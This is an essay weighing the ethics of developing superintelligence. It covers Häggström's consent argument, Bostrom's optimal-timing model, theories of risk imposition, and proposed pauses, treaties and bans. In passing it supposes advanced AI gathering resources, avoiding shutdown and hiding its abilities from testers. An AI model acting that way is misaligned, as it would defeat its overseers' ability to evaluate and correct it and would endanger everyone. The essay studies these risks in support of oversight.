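The mathematician Olle Häggström, one of these critics, explains the danger roughly as follows. People will probably be able to build machines far better than humans at everything needed to take over the world. Unless the builders align a machine's goals with human values, it may pursue other goals in ways that harm people. Almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources and without being switched off, so the machine could come into conflict with people without hating them. Nobody yet knows how to align such a machine reliably.

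### The taxi and the bridge

Häggström imagines a passenger in a taxi with two close relatives when a canal bridge ahead begins to lift. The driver, annoyed at the delay, suggests jumping the gap. This would save five minutes but carry a 1 per cent chance of a crash that kills all four people in the car, so any sensible passenger would refuse.

Häggström published the example in August 2025, when OpenAI was about to release its model GPT-5, and he compares the driver with the company's chief executive, Sam Altman. He admits that the cases differ, because nobody knew the probability of disaster from GPT-5 and there was far more to gain and to lose. The driver had also asked his passengers, while Altman had asked almost none of the eight billion people he might be endangering. Häggström thinks these differences make Altman's duty of restraint even greater than the driver's.

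The example makes the benefit trivial, which helps his case. If one passenger were having a heart attack and the hospital were across the canal, the jump might be worth the risk, though the driver would still have to ask the others.

Häggström finds the nearest precedent in the Trinity test of July 1945, the first nuclear explosion. Some physicists had worried that it might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. Three of them studied the problem and thought this very unlikely, but in their report, dated 1946, they still called further work "highly desirable". The test went ahead anyway, and because the project was secret, nobody outside it could object. Physicists now know that the atmosphere could not have ignited, but the people in charge did not know it then. Häggström sees a similar pattern in OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4. The company judged that the model probably could not yet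 copy itself and gather resources on its own, said the risk needed more research, and released the model.

The leaders of these companies know about the risk. In 2023 Altman described the worst case as "lights out for all of us", and Dario Amodei, who heads the rival company Anthropic, put the risk at 10 to 25 per cent. Häggström suggests several reasons why they continue, including the belief that somebody else will build superintelligence if they do not. If that were true, one company's restraint might save nobody. But every company can say the same about the others, and by acting on this belief they together create the danger that each treats as unavoidable.

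### How much risk is acceptable?

Some risks are too small to matter. Häggström would not object to a 1 in 10³⁰ chance that a new model ends civilisation, because even crossing a street probably has a larger chance of starting a chain of events that leads to global catastrophe. It is hard to decide how far above that level to set the limit for acceptable risk.

Suppose that a model has a one-in-a-million chance of killing all eight billion people. The expected number of deaths is then:

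8,000,000,000 × 0.000001 = 8,000.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007), multiplying the probability of a harm by its severity in this way gives the standard technical meaning of "risk" in many disciplines. Eight thousand deaths would be a terrible toll for one product. Häggström takes the figure seriously but does not treat it as decisive, because philosophers still disagree about multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous losses. If the calculation also includes the 10¹⁶ people who might live on Earth in the future, the expected loss from the same risk is 10 billion lives. He leaves future people out of his argument because he thinks the danger to people alive now is reason enough to act.

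In 2023 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed the name "Faust parameter" for the highest risk of extinction that a person would accept in exchange for continued AI development. He put his own at 2 per cent, partly because AI might save humanity from other dangers. Häggström does not give his own Faust parameter, but he judges the current risk to be well into double digits and far above what he would accept.

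Aaronson's figure covers AI development as a whole. Häggström warns against applying it separately to each new model, because the risks accumulate. If each of n releases carries an independent 2 per cent risk of extinction, the chance that at least one causes it is 1 − 0.98ⁿ, which passes 50 per cent at the 35th release. To keep the total within 2 per cent over 35 releases, each could carry a risk of only about 1 in 1,700. Real releases are not independent, since each model resembles earlier ones, so the total would probably grow more slowly.

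OpenAI has since released GPT-5 and several successors, and no such catastrophe has followed. This is weaker evidence of safety than it may seem, because ten releases that each carried a 2 per cent risk would all go well about 82 per cent of the time. Later models are also more capable, so the record of earlier ones may not apply to them.

Nobody can measure the real risk of death from superintelligence. Developers test their models before release, but Häggström argues that no finite set of tests can cover every situation a model will encounter, and that a clever enough model could hide its abilities from the testers. He wants developers to show that the risk is small before they release anything. The uncertainty also makes informed consent harder to obtain, because experts disagree about whether the risk is negligible or higher than one in ten.

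### Democratic consent instead of individual consent

Häggström thinks the companies building superintelligence need the collective consent of the population, given democratically. He does not require each person's permission, because he accepts Hansson's point that individual vetoes would block any large project. He adds that such vetoes would have stopped much of the technological progress that made societies rich. Collective consent would take elections in which AI risk was a central issue and voters were well informed about it, and he sees neither condition met at present.

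He would require this consent even if superintelligence killed nobody, because it would still disrupt every part of the labour market and transform the rest of society. These changes are a much weaker reason to demand a vote than the risk of death. Cars and the internet also transformed societies without a vote, and few people now think that made them illegitimate.

Even if 60 per cent of the world's population voted to build superintelligence, the other 3.2 billion people would bear a risk they had not accepted. A majority can reasonably decide where to build a power station, but hardly anyone thinks it may impose any risk of death it likes on the minority. Even with democratic consent, then, there would need to be some limit on the risk.

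### Bostrom's surgery analogy

Nick Bostrom agrees that superintelligence could kill everyone, but he thinks critics who compare its development to Russian roulette forget how dangerous life is without it. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease. Without an operation, the patient can expect to live a few more months, with a small risk of dying each day. The operation might kill him immediately, but if it succeeds he will have many more years in better health. He could also wait for a more skilful surgeon, but he might die first.

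Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares called their book against superintelligence *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Bostrom replies that one could equally say "if nobody builds it, everyone dies". About 62 million people die every year, and he expects that an aligned superintelligence could speed up medical research enough to cure all diseases and restore old people to youthful health.

He begins with a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If everyone kept the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 per cent a year, they would live for about 1,400 years on average. Let x be the probability that launching superintelligence kills everyone immediately. Launching it increases life expectancy if:

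(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, and therefore x < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 0.97.

So by this measure people gain from the launch unless the risk of universal death is above about 97 per cent. The threshold is so high because 1,400 is so much larger than 40. If superintelligence raised life expectancy only to 60 years, the condition would be:

(1 − x) × 60 > 40, and therefore x < 1/3.

A one-in-three threshold is far below 97 per cent but still much higher than Aaronson's 2 per cent. If those 60 years were also twice as good as life is now, the threshold would rise to two-thirds. A 10 per cent risk of extinction would be offset if the survivors lived about four and a half years longer.

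### When to operate

The choice is rarely between now and never, because developers can also wait while researchers make the technology safer. Bostrom gives a formula for the best delay, t\*:

t\* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

In the formula, m₀ is the yearly death rate now (1/40), m₁ is the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400), p₀ is the chance that launching today would kill everyone, and r is the rate at which safety research reduces that chance. If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, it is best to launch immediately.

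Each year of waiting makes the launch safer, but about one person in forty dies before it happens. Waiting is worthwhile as long as the gain in safety is larger than that loss. If the risk starts at 50 per cent, Bostrom's formulas give these results:

| Yearly fall in AI risk | Best delay | Risk at launch | Best delay with 3% discounting | Risk at launch with 3% discounting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
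| 1% | None | 50% | 29 years | 37% |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 19% | 11.3 years | 15% |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3% | 3.9 years | 3% |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1% | 1.7 years | 1% |

Without discounting, both very slow and very fast progress favour an early launch. Slow progress makes waiting pointless, while fast progress soon makes the launch fairly safe.

If the risk of killing everyone falls by 10 per cent a year, launching immediately gives people an average of 700 more years of life. The best choice under this model is to wait 9.4 years, which gives them about 910 years but still carries almost a one-in-five chance of killing everyone. Waiting 50 years would reduce the risk to about 0.3 per cent, but the average would be only about 430 years, because roughly 70 per cent of the people now alive would already have died.

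Discounting means giving less weight to years of life further in the future. It makes the centuries after a successful launch count for much less, while an early death remains almost as bad, so the best delay is usually longer. When safety improves by only 1 per cent a year, a 3 per cent discount rate changes the best choice from launching immediately to waiting 29 years. The effect can reverse if life after superintelligence would be much better than life now, because impatient people would want that better life sooner. Bostrom also allows for caution about large gambles, since few people would toss a coin to decide between doubling their remaining life and dying at once. Such caution lengthens the delays, but not dramatically.

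Bostrom expects safety research to speed up once developers have a system ready to launch, because researchers can then study it directly and use it to help with their work. He expects very rapid progress for weeks or months, fast progress for perhaps another year, and diminishing returns after that. He therefore favours reaching that stage quickly and then pausing for a few months or years before full deployment, a strategy he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He says the length of the pause should depend on safety tests, but that tests help only if the people in charge are willing to act on them.

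### Who gains most from speed

People who are old or seriously ill have the most to gain from an early launch of superintelligence, because they may not live to see a later one. Poor and unhappy people also have less to lose from a failed launch and more to gain from a successful one.

If the risk again starts at 50 per cent and falls by a tenth each year, the formula gives a best launch date of today for someone who can expect to live another 8 years, and about 13 years from now for someone with 60 years left. No launch date is best for everyone, so humanity as a whole is unlike a single patient.

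Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to the worst-off would favour an earlier launch. One objection is that people who reach about 70 have already had a full life, so the young should take priority, which would favour a longer delay. Bostrom rejects this because old age seems less worth extending mainly when it brings illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might remove. Some old people would prefer to wait for their grandchildren's sake, though some young people would want to hurry for their parents' sake.

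### Badly made pauses

Bostrom warns that a badly implemented pause could do more harm than good, even if a delay would be best in theory. If it comes too early, people may be less willing to pause later, when pausing would be more useful. The work might also move to less careful developers or secret military programmes. If chips and algorithms kept improving during the pause, AI could advance very suddenly when the pause ended. Enforcing a pause could require a powerful system of control, and a pause meant to be temporary might become permanent.

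Bostrom gives no probabilities for the items on his list, so it does not show that a pause would be worse than continuing, only that the best delay in the model may not be available in practice. He is least worried about a pause in which the leading company uses its lead to do extra safety work, because that pause would end when a competitor caught up. In early 2026 he thought any such lead was only a few months. A company that paused this way would still decide for everyone how much risk was acceptable when it resumed.

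### The patient who refuses

A heart patient decides for himself whether to have an operation, and his refusal doesn't stop other patients from having theirs. Superintelligence would put everyone at risk at once, including people who had refused the risk. The rules of consent in surgery therefore count against launching it without consent.

The analogy also makes the risk seem better understood than it is. Heart surgeons can tell a patient how many people died in thousands of earlier operations, but nobody has launched superintelligence before. Its developers also stand to gain far more wealth and power from launching it than most surgeons do from an operation.

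In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström complains that Bostrom "says not a word about consent". He considers the consent of a solid majority of the world's population a reasonable minimum, though he would not demand everyone's agreement. He also objects that Bostrom counts mostly how long and how well people would live and neglects most of their other preferences. If people are horrified by the gamble of building superintelligence, he thinks it would be paternalistic to impose it on the ground that it serves their true interests.

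When a critic raised a similar objection online, Bostrom replied that the patient presumably makes the final decision but can still benefit from an analysis of the trade-offs. Similarly, he argued, one can study the consequences of launching superintelligence at different times regardless of who ought to decide. He added that the actual decision process would probably be neither morally ideal nor fully legitimate. This is a fair defence of doing the calculation, but it means that the calculation is only advice, like a doctor's, and does not entitle anyone to proceed.

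Bostrom cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over to show that old people value staying alive. More than two-thirds of the patients would give up at most a month of a remaining year to have excellent health. The people who might have had to decide for them systematically underestimated how reluctant they were to give up time, so the study is also a reason to ask people what they want.

### What the model leaves out

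Bostrom says that he considers only the interests of people who already exist, and that his analysis does not imply any particular policy. In the online discussion, he said that he would not defend this focus on existing people as the correct moral view overall, but that it may be one part of a more plausible view and is worth studying separately. His earlier work emphasised future generations, for whose sake even a very long delay could be justified if it made extinction less likely.

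These limits greatly affect the result. In the example where the best delay is 9.4 years, people willing to give up a tenth of their expected years of life for future generations could wait about 20 years instead, which would reduce the risk at launch from 19 to about 6 per cent. Someone who cares even moderately about humanity's future could therefore accept Bostrom's other assumptions and still want to wait twice as long.

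Critics have also asked how likely medicine is to extend life without superintelligence. Bostrom agrees that effective anti-ageing treatments would justify a longer delay. He calculates that if ageing slowed by 90 per cent within five years, waiting 50 years would lead to no more deaths than waiting less than 10 years does now. But he treats this as a separate scenario and does not estimate how likely it is, so his main results may exaggerate the harm of waiting.

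Häggström suspects that Bostrom wants to publish striking conclusions and then disown them as mere results of his assumptions. Bostrom conceded online that people might well quote the paper carelessly. His abstract encourages this to some extent, because its claim that high probabilities of catastrophe are "often worth accepting" is much stronger than the claim that launching superintelligence would increase average life expectancy.

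### A chance that everyone dies, or the certainty that some do

Bostrom notes that x could also stand for the fraction of humanity that dies in the launch. A critic pointed out that the model therefore treats two very different policies as equally good. The first carries a 19 per cent chance that everyone dies. The second is certain to kill 19 per cent of people, about 1.5 billion, while the rest live for 1,400 years on average. Most people would consider the second policy an atrocity, however long the survivors lived.

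The critic adds that universal death is worse, because nobody would be left to have children or continue anything people valued. Anyone who cares even slightly about this should therefore object at least as strongly to the gamble as to the killing.

Bostrom replied that he had not meant to show that a 97 per cent risk was acceptable, only that life expectancy would increase at any risk below that. He also argued that killing people chosen by lottery may be morally different from allowing technological progress to continue, even if the expected results are the same. He added that killing some people to benefit the rest would produce extreme inequality, while gambling on superintelligence would treat everyone alike.

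The difference between killing people and letting them die might excuse a government that fails to stop a company, but it does much less to excuse the company, which would launch the system itself. The point about inequality is sound, but equal treatment would be little comfort if everyone died.

The objection does not rule out every risk, however. A vaccine with a one-in-a-million risk of death would almost certainly kill some people if everyone took it, but most people would still accept it if the disease was bad enough. The comparison with certain deaths shows how large a 19 per cent risk is, but a further principle is needed to determine which risks people may impose on one another.

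### Why nobody can forbid all risk

If everyone had an absolute right not to be put at risk, nobody could drive a car or use a gas cooker in a block of flats. Philosophers call this the problem of paralysis. Robert Nozick raised it by asking how small a probability of harm can be and still violate someone's rights. Utilitarians avoid the problem by weighing total benefits against total harms, but *Risk Ethics* points out that they then see no moral difference between taking a risk oneself and imposing it on someone else for the same gain. Häggström's complaint depends on that difference, which Bostrom's averages leave out.

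*A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis* examines two ways to keep a right against having risks imposed on one without forbidding ordinary life. The first treats a risk as a violation only if it exceeds a threshold. The second lets people infringe the right if they compensate those they put at risk. The article finds serious practical problems with both and concludes that the right probably cannot survive without a good account of where the threshold lies.

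The Faust parameter is a threshold of this kind, but Aaronson offers his 2 per cent as a personal judgement. He can use it to decide which gambles to accept for himself, but not which ones he may impose on a neighbour whose limit is one in a million.

In *Risk and Rights*, Steigleder (2012) seeks principles that respect the rights of both the people who impose risks and those who bear them. This is easier for driving, since most drivers are also at risk from other drivers. But a few companies are building superintelligence, and nearly everyone else would bear the risk without imposing a similar one in return.

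### Fair exchange and compensation

Hansson's own solution is based on fair exchange. He argues that everyone has a presumptive right not to be put at risk by others, but that a risk is acceptable if it is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that benefits the person exposed. Traffic could meet this condition, because a cyclist endangered by delivery vans also depends on the goods they bring.

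Bostrom's model can be read as an argument that superintelligence would also meet Hansson's condition, since everyone might gain centuries of life. But he assumes that the benefits would reach everyone, and he leaves aside whether some countries or companies would take most of them. Timing matters too, because a launch today might benefit someone with 8 years left to live, while someone with 60 years left would do better to wait. To satisfy Hansson's condition, the companies building superintelligence would at least have to guarantee that everyone would share in the benefits, and wait until the launch was a good bet for young people as well.

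Compensation is the usual remedy when a useful activity occasionally injures someone, but after an extinction nobody would be left to pay or receive it. The companies could not afford to pay people in advance. American government agencies typically value preventing one death at around $10 million, so compensation for a 2 per cent risk of death would be $200,000 per person. The total for eight billion people would be $1,600 trillion, more than ten times what the world produces in a year. Many countries use much lower values, but even at a tenth of the American value, the bill would exceed the world's annual output.

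### Contractualism before and after the outcome

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon's contractualism offers another way to decide which risks are permissible. On this theory, an act is wrong if no principle that allowed it could be justified to each person it affects. Endörfer (2025), in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, explains that only individuals' complaints count and that they may not be added together. It would therefore be wrong to kill one man to spare ten million people slight discomfort, because his complaint is far stronger than any one of theirs.

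Contractualists disagree about when to compare people's complaints. Endörfer discusses ten million people who live under flight paths but never fly, each with a one-in-a-million chance of serious injury from falling debris. The *ex ante* view judges the risk before anyone knows the outcome, so each of them has only a tiny complaint and air travel is permissible. The *ex post* view gives full weight to foreseeable injuries. Somebody will almost certainly lose an arm, and on this view that person's complaint outweighs any passenger's interest in flying.

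The *ex post* view seems to forbid air travel and many other ordinary activities, though *The Luckless and the Doomed* (2018) argues that the view is still a serious option. The *ex ante* view allows these activities, but Endörfer objects that it cannot explain why an injured farmer should receive full compensation. If losing an arm calls for a million dollars in compensation, a one-in-a-million risk of losing it calls for only one dollar. Endörfer thinks the *ex post* view can allow many of these activities if those who benefit properly compensate the victims.

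Superintelligence does not fit this debate well, because its risks to different people are not independent. Each person is probably safe from falling debris, but someone will almost certainly be hurt. If superintelligence has a 2 per cent chance of killing everyone, however, there is a 98 per cent chance that it kills nobody. Since no death is foreseeable in Endörfer's sense, even the *ex post* view might discount the harm. That view could then imply that air travel is harder to justify than a risk of killing everyone, which suggests that contractualists need a separate rule for risks that everyone shares.

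The answer is clearer on the *ex ante* view. Each person has a substantial complaint, because a 2 per cent chance of death is 20,000 times the chance of injury from the falling debris. However, people who are dying have a serious complaint against delay, because they would lose their only chance of a much longer life. Under contractualism, the healthy majority cannot override that complaint simply by being more numerous.

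The two complaints are still not equal, because the dying person is asking for rescue while the healthy person is asking others not to endanger her. A transplant surgeon may not force an unwilling donor to take a 19 per cent risk of death, even if the operation would probably save a patient and increase total years of life. The duty of easy rescue does not require anyone to accept such a risk either. The dying person's claim would be much stronger if the risk were one in a million, but nobody can show that it is anywhere near that low.

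## Proposals to pause or ban advanced AI

Governments could forbid companies to build superintelligence on the grounds that companies should not put everyone at risk of extinction without asking. But a ban would also be imposed on everyone without asking, including people who would have accepted the risk, such as patients who might die before the ban ended.

### From a six-month pause to a ban with two conditions

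In 2023, more than 1,000 industry leaders and scientists signed an open letter calling on AI laboratories to "immediately pause for at least 6 months", according to *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from the office of Senator Bernie Sanders. The letter covered the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not pause quickly. *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026) quotes the signatories' view that such decisions "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders". No leading laboratory paused, and Elon Musk, who had signed the letter, founded the AI company xAI the same year.

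The Statement on Superintelligence, published in October 2025, called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until two conditions are met. Scientists must broadly agree that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and the project must have "strong public buy-in". Its signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

The pause could have ended after six months whether or not anyone had made AI safer, but the ban would continue until both conditions held, even if that took decades.

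The second condition, strong public buy-in, is about consent. Even if every scientist agreed that superintelligence would be safe, the public could refuse it, as a patient can refuse a safe operation. Strong buy-in does not require unanimity, so the consent would be collective rather than individual. The Statement does not specify who would judge whether the conditions were met, or what share of scientists or voters would be enough.

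The Statement is narrower than the letter in one respect. The letter called for a halt to work on any model better than the best one at the time, while the Statement covers only superintelligence and doesn't specify which steps towards it a government should stop. A ban on the last step alone would be hard to enforce, because nobody knows in advance which training run will produce superintelligence.

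### A draft treaty led by the United States and China

A month after the Statement, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) described how such a prohibition could work. The paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky and Soares lead, and its draft treaty is based largely on arms control agreements.

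The draft forbids developers from using more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations to train a model. Training runs of between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and smaller runs need no permission. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, three times the upper limit. People could keep using existing models, including those above the limit, but could not retrain them on a large scale.

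Governments would have 120 days to bring every large cluster of AI chips into declared facilities that inspectors can visit. A cluster counts as large if it is more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Sixteen H100s take about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴, so a hobbyist would be unlikely to break the rules. Inspectors could install cameras, measure power use and rerun some of the declared work to check that the owner had described it truthfully. If the inspectors could not tell what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off.

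The draft also restricts research into better training methods and more efficient AI chips. Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but argue that limits on chips would soon be useless without these restrictions. The number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability has been falling by a factor of three each year. If that continues, a dangerous system that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would take only 10²² in about 4.2 years. Anyone with 16 chips could then train it in a week, and governments would have to monitor private computers as well as data centres. Restricting the work of some thousands of researchers is partly a way to avoid this wider monitoring.

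Each country would set its own penalties for people who broke the rules, but the penalties would have to be severe enough to deter them. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments might consider treating a deliberate attempt to build superintelligence as a crime against humanity. If a country broke the ban, the others would begin with diplomacy and sanctions. As a last resort, they could sabotage its data centres or attack them militarily.

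The United States and China, which together have about a fifth of the world's population, would form an Executive Council, and each would have a veto. The council could admit other countries later. Until then, they could recommend changes to the treaty, but the council could ignore their recommendations.

The treaty has no end date. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting the ban after researchers have solved alignment problems consistently for several years and agree on which methods work. They also want controls on misuse and a closely monitored international project to build the technology. Unlike the Statement, they don't require public buy-in, so the two governments could end the ban without asking their own citizens or those of other countries.

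A country could withdraw from the treaty with a year's notice, but this would not free it from the ban. It would have to give up or disable its large chip clusters, and the remaining members could still act against any attempt it made to build superintelligence.

### The American and British bills

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the US Congress on 23 September 2026, which would permanently forbid anyone to build or deploy superintelligence. Stan (2026) reports in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* that the bill defines superintelligence as either a system that outperforms people in most domains or tasks, or one that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity.

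The bill would also ban any system with a "precursor" trait. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), these traits include the ability to deceive humans, modify the system's own functions, and help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.

Work on systems trained with 10²⁵ operations or more, ten times the draft treaty's limit, would stop at once. The pause would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Developers of advanced AI would then need a charter from the department, and its approval before releasing a system to the public.

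The length of the pause would depend on politics because its end is tied to the department's staffing. Congress could prolong the pause for years by refusing to fund the department, and a president who favoured the industry could fill the posts quickly and approve weak rules.

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of their plan, proposes prison sentences of up to 20 years for people who break the law and compares this with existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face the "corporate death penalty", which usually means the state dissolves them. A new department would monitor frontier systems at every stage and supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. The bill would require the government to seek international agreements, but the American ban would not depend on them.

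*Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reports that the bill has little chance of passing in the current Republican-controlled Congress. In November Casar proposed a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs better AI, and said even some Republicans might support it.

Perrigo (2026) reports in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* that British lawmakers have a bill with the same aim. Google DeepMind is based in London, so a British ban would affect one of the leading developers. But it would leave people in Britain exposed to whatever American or Chinese companies built, just as Florida's ban on geoengineering cannot keep out particles that another country releases. A national ban is useful mainly if it persuades other countries to adopt one.

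### Whom a ban would coerce

Criminal penalties would threaten a fairly small group. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff and that about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences. Some of these people would have to give up work they had trained for years to do. Governments could interview them and track where they worked.

The draft treaty also forbids countries to fund, teach or publish prohibited research, and requires secure channels for reporting accidental discoveries. The treaty could therefore stop a student who thought of a much better training method from telling anyone but the authorities. The United States has treated some information about nuclear weapons this way since 1946, though the Supreme Court has never ruled on whether the practice is constitutional.

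Paying researchers to do other work would be milder than threatening them. In the 1990s, governments set up an international centre to keep Soviet nuclear scientists in peaceful work. A similar scheme for AI researchers would be expensive, because their employers pay them far more than Soviet laboratories paid physicists, but it would leave them better off than a ban alone.

Chip owners could keep their property but would lose much of their control over it, because they would need approval to move chips and would have to accept inspections. Countries outside the treaty could not buy AI chips from its members and could face military action over a rule they had never accepted. The harm principle gives some support for this, because refusing to sign does not entitle a country to endanger people elsewhere. But the governments that judged the danger would also have the most to gain from staying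 ahead in AI.

Some patients could die because a ban delayed cures, though the ban would not threaten them with any penalty. Both proposals try to limit this loss. The draft treaty permits research on medical diagnosis and drug discovery, and its technical body could allow larger training runs for medicine. Casar says the bill would not pause all AI and he hopes for "medical breakthroughs". Patients would lose only the cures that need more general systems, but Bostrom expects the largest gains to come from such systems.

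Whether this loss wrongs the patients depends on the baseline. They lose nothing compared with present medicine, but they may lose many years of life compared with the future they could otherwise expect. Zimmerman's employer wronged the islander by preventing anyone from building a boat, and a government that bans superintelligence also blocks a possible means of escape. But the employer did it to get cheap labour, while the government would do it because building superintelligence might kill everyone, including the patients.

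A vaccine mandate is almost the reverse of an AI ban. The mandate requires a physical intervention for nearly everyone, but it usually takes a few minutes, and people who refuse can often pay a modest fine. An AI ban involves no physical intervention and requires nothing of most people, but a few face the threat of long prison sentences. Nobody can be allowed to refuse, because a single project to build superintelligence might be enough for a catastrophe.

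In that respect the ban resembles compulsory moral enhancement. But governments can identify most of the people able to build superintelligence, because building it takes thousands of expensive chips. As long as training requires that many, the ban is much less intrusive than treating or watching eight billion people.

### Applying the four-factor test

Savulescu's four-factor test requires a grave problem and a measure that is safe and effective, better than milder ones, and proportionate in the burden it imposes. Extinction is as grave as any harm could be, but a one-in-a-billion chance of it would not justify prison sentences. Scher and colleagues consider even a 10 per cent chance unacceptable. They cite a 2023 survey in which 38 per cent of respondents from top AI conferences put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, at 10 per cent or more, while most put it lower.

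Whether a pause is justified also depends on how much safer each year of delay would make the technology. If launching superintelligence now has a probability p of killing all eight billion people, and a year's delay would remove a share s of that risk, the delay would avert p × s × 8 billion deaths on average.

If a successful superintelligence would have prevented all of the roughly 62 million deaths each year, a year's delay would result in (1 − p) × 62 million preventable deaths on average, where p is the probability that the launch kills everyone. The factor is 1 − p because a launch that killed everyone would not have prevented those deaths.

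| Chance of catastrophe now | Share of that risk a year's delay would remove | Average deaths averted | Average deaths from delay, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1% | 40 million | 31 million |
| 10% | 10% | 80 million | 56 million |
| 10% | 1% | 8 million | 56 million |
| 1% | 10% | 8 million | 61 million |

By this measure, a one-year ban is worthwhile in the first two cases. In the other two, it leads to more deaths than it prevents, unless superintelligence would prevent fewer than about one in eight deaths. Counting future generations would strengthen the case for a ban. Using Bostrom's model would weaken it, because he assumes that one person in forty dies each year, about three times the present rate.

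Nobody knows how much a delay would reduce the risk from advanced AI, just as nobody knows how large that risk is. A delay would remove much of the risk if it gave researchers time to solve alignment, but little if they could make progress only by studying the advanced systems that a ban would prevent. It could even add risk if development moved to secret military programmes.

Savulescu's test also counts only the benefit a measure adds over the next best option. Suppose that p is 10 per cent and a year's delay would remove 10 per cent of the risk, as in the second row. A ban would then pass the test if there were no alternative. But if compulsory testing and licensing would remove half as much risk without any delay, the ban would save only 40 million more lives than they would. That is fewer than the 56 million that might be lost through the delay, so the ban would fail.

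Scher and colleagues doubt that licensing would achieve so much, because regulators do not know how to align superintelligence either. This is a strong objection to licensing superintelligence but a weaker one to licensing earlier systems, since regulators can at least stop a company from releasing a model that fails safety tests. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI, praised Sanders and Casar for taking the risk seriously but called for "a more measured approach".

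The ban must also be safe, and enforcing it by military force might not be. If enforcement carried a 1 per cent chance of a war that killed a billion people, it would cause 10 million deaths on average. Adding those deaths would raise the total from 31 million to 41 million, which would reverse the conclusion in the first row.

### Could assurance replace coercion?

Governments would need less coercion if the developers wanted to slow down. In January 2026 Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, said he would support a pause if he knew other companies and countries had paused too. A month later, Anthropic's Dario Amodei said he was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow development if other countries did the same.

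In September, Roll Call reported calls from industry and government for a pause on the most advanced AI. Barrett (2026) reports in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* that technology executives urged the United Nations to act. President Trump resisted calls for more government oversight, which put him at odds with Amodei, Altman and Musk.

By early December, Congress had not passed a pause and the leading companies were still competing. Their executives had mostly offered to slow down if others did, so continuing to compete was consistent with what they had said. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) cites a November estimate by METR, an independent evaluator, that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025.

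The political theorist Hélène Landemore and Audrey Tang, formerly Taiwan's digital minister, argue that such a race is a stag hunt, and that the solution is assurance rather than coercion. Noema published their essay, *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, on 23 September 2026. In a stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only if both keep to the plan, but either can catch a hare alone. Both would rather share the stag, and each gives up on it only for fear that the other will leave.

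Suppose that two companies each value joint restraint at 4, racing while the other holds back at 3, a race between both at 2, and holding back alone at 0. If a company thinks its rival will hold back with probability q, it does better by holding back too when:

4q > 3q + 2(1 − q), and therefore q > 2/3.

Here, each company would hold back if it had enough evidence that the other would too, without any threat of punishment. But a company that valued winning alone at 5 would do better to race, no matter how sure it was that its rival would hold back. That would make the race a prisoner's dilemma, in which assurance is not enough. Trump seems to see the race that way. He told the UN General Assembly in September that "whoever wins superintelligence wins".

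The executives' statements are weak evidence of a stag hunt, because a company that expects its rivals to keep going gives nothing up by promising to stop if they stop. Companies also differ, and one that prefers to win could spoil the agreement for the rest. If a company has nine rivals and each is independently 95 per cent likely to hold back, the chance that all nine do is 0.95⁹, or about 63 per cent. With the values above, the company would keep racing.

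Assuring a company that its rivals have stopped also requires some compulsion, because inspectors must be able to enter a rival's data centres even if the rival objects. Casar rejects voluntary commitments on the grounds that no other industry works that way. One law could still combine the two approaches, with compulsory inspections to reassure developers who want to slow down and penalties for those who do not.

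### Countries that stay outside

If only cautious countries stop, others could overtake them. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If only the United States and China agreed to pause, a developer elsewhere might catch up in a couple of years. Some people in the industry therefore oppose a compulsory American pause without an international agreement.

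Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, reply that racing is dangerous for the country that races, because it might lose, the rivalry might lead to war, and the winner might be unable to control what it had built. They add that China does not yet seem determined to race to superintelligence. Being overtaken is therefore a serious disadvantage if the rival can control its system, but finishing first brings no benefit if nobody can. An American government that is unsure whether anyone could control such a system still has a reason to seek an agreement before pausing for long.

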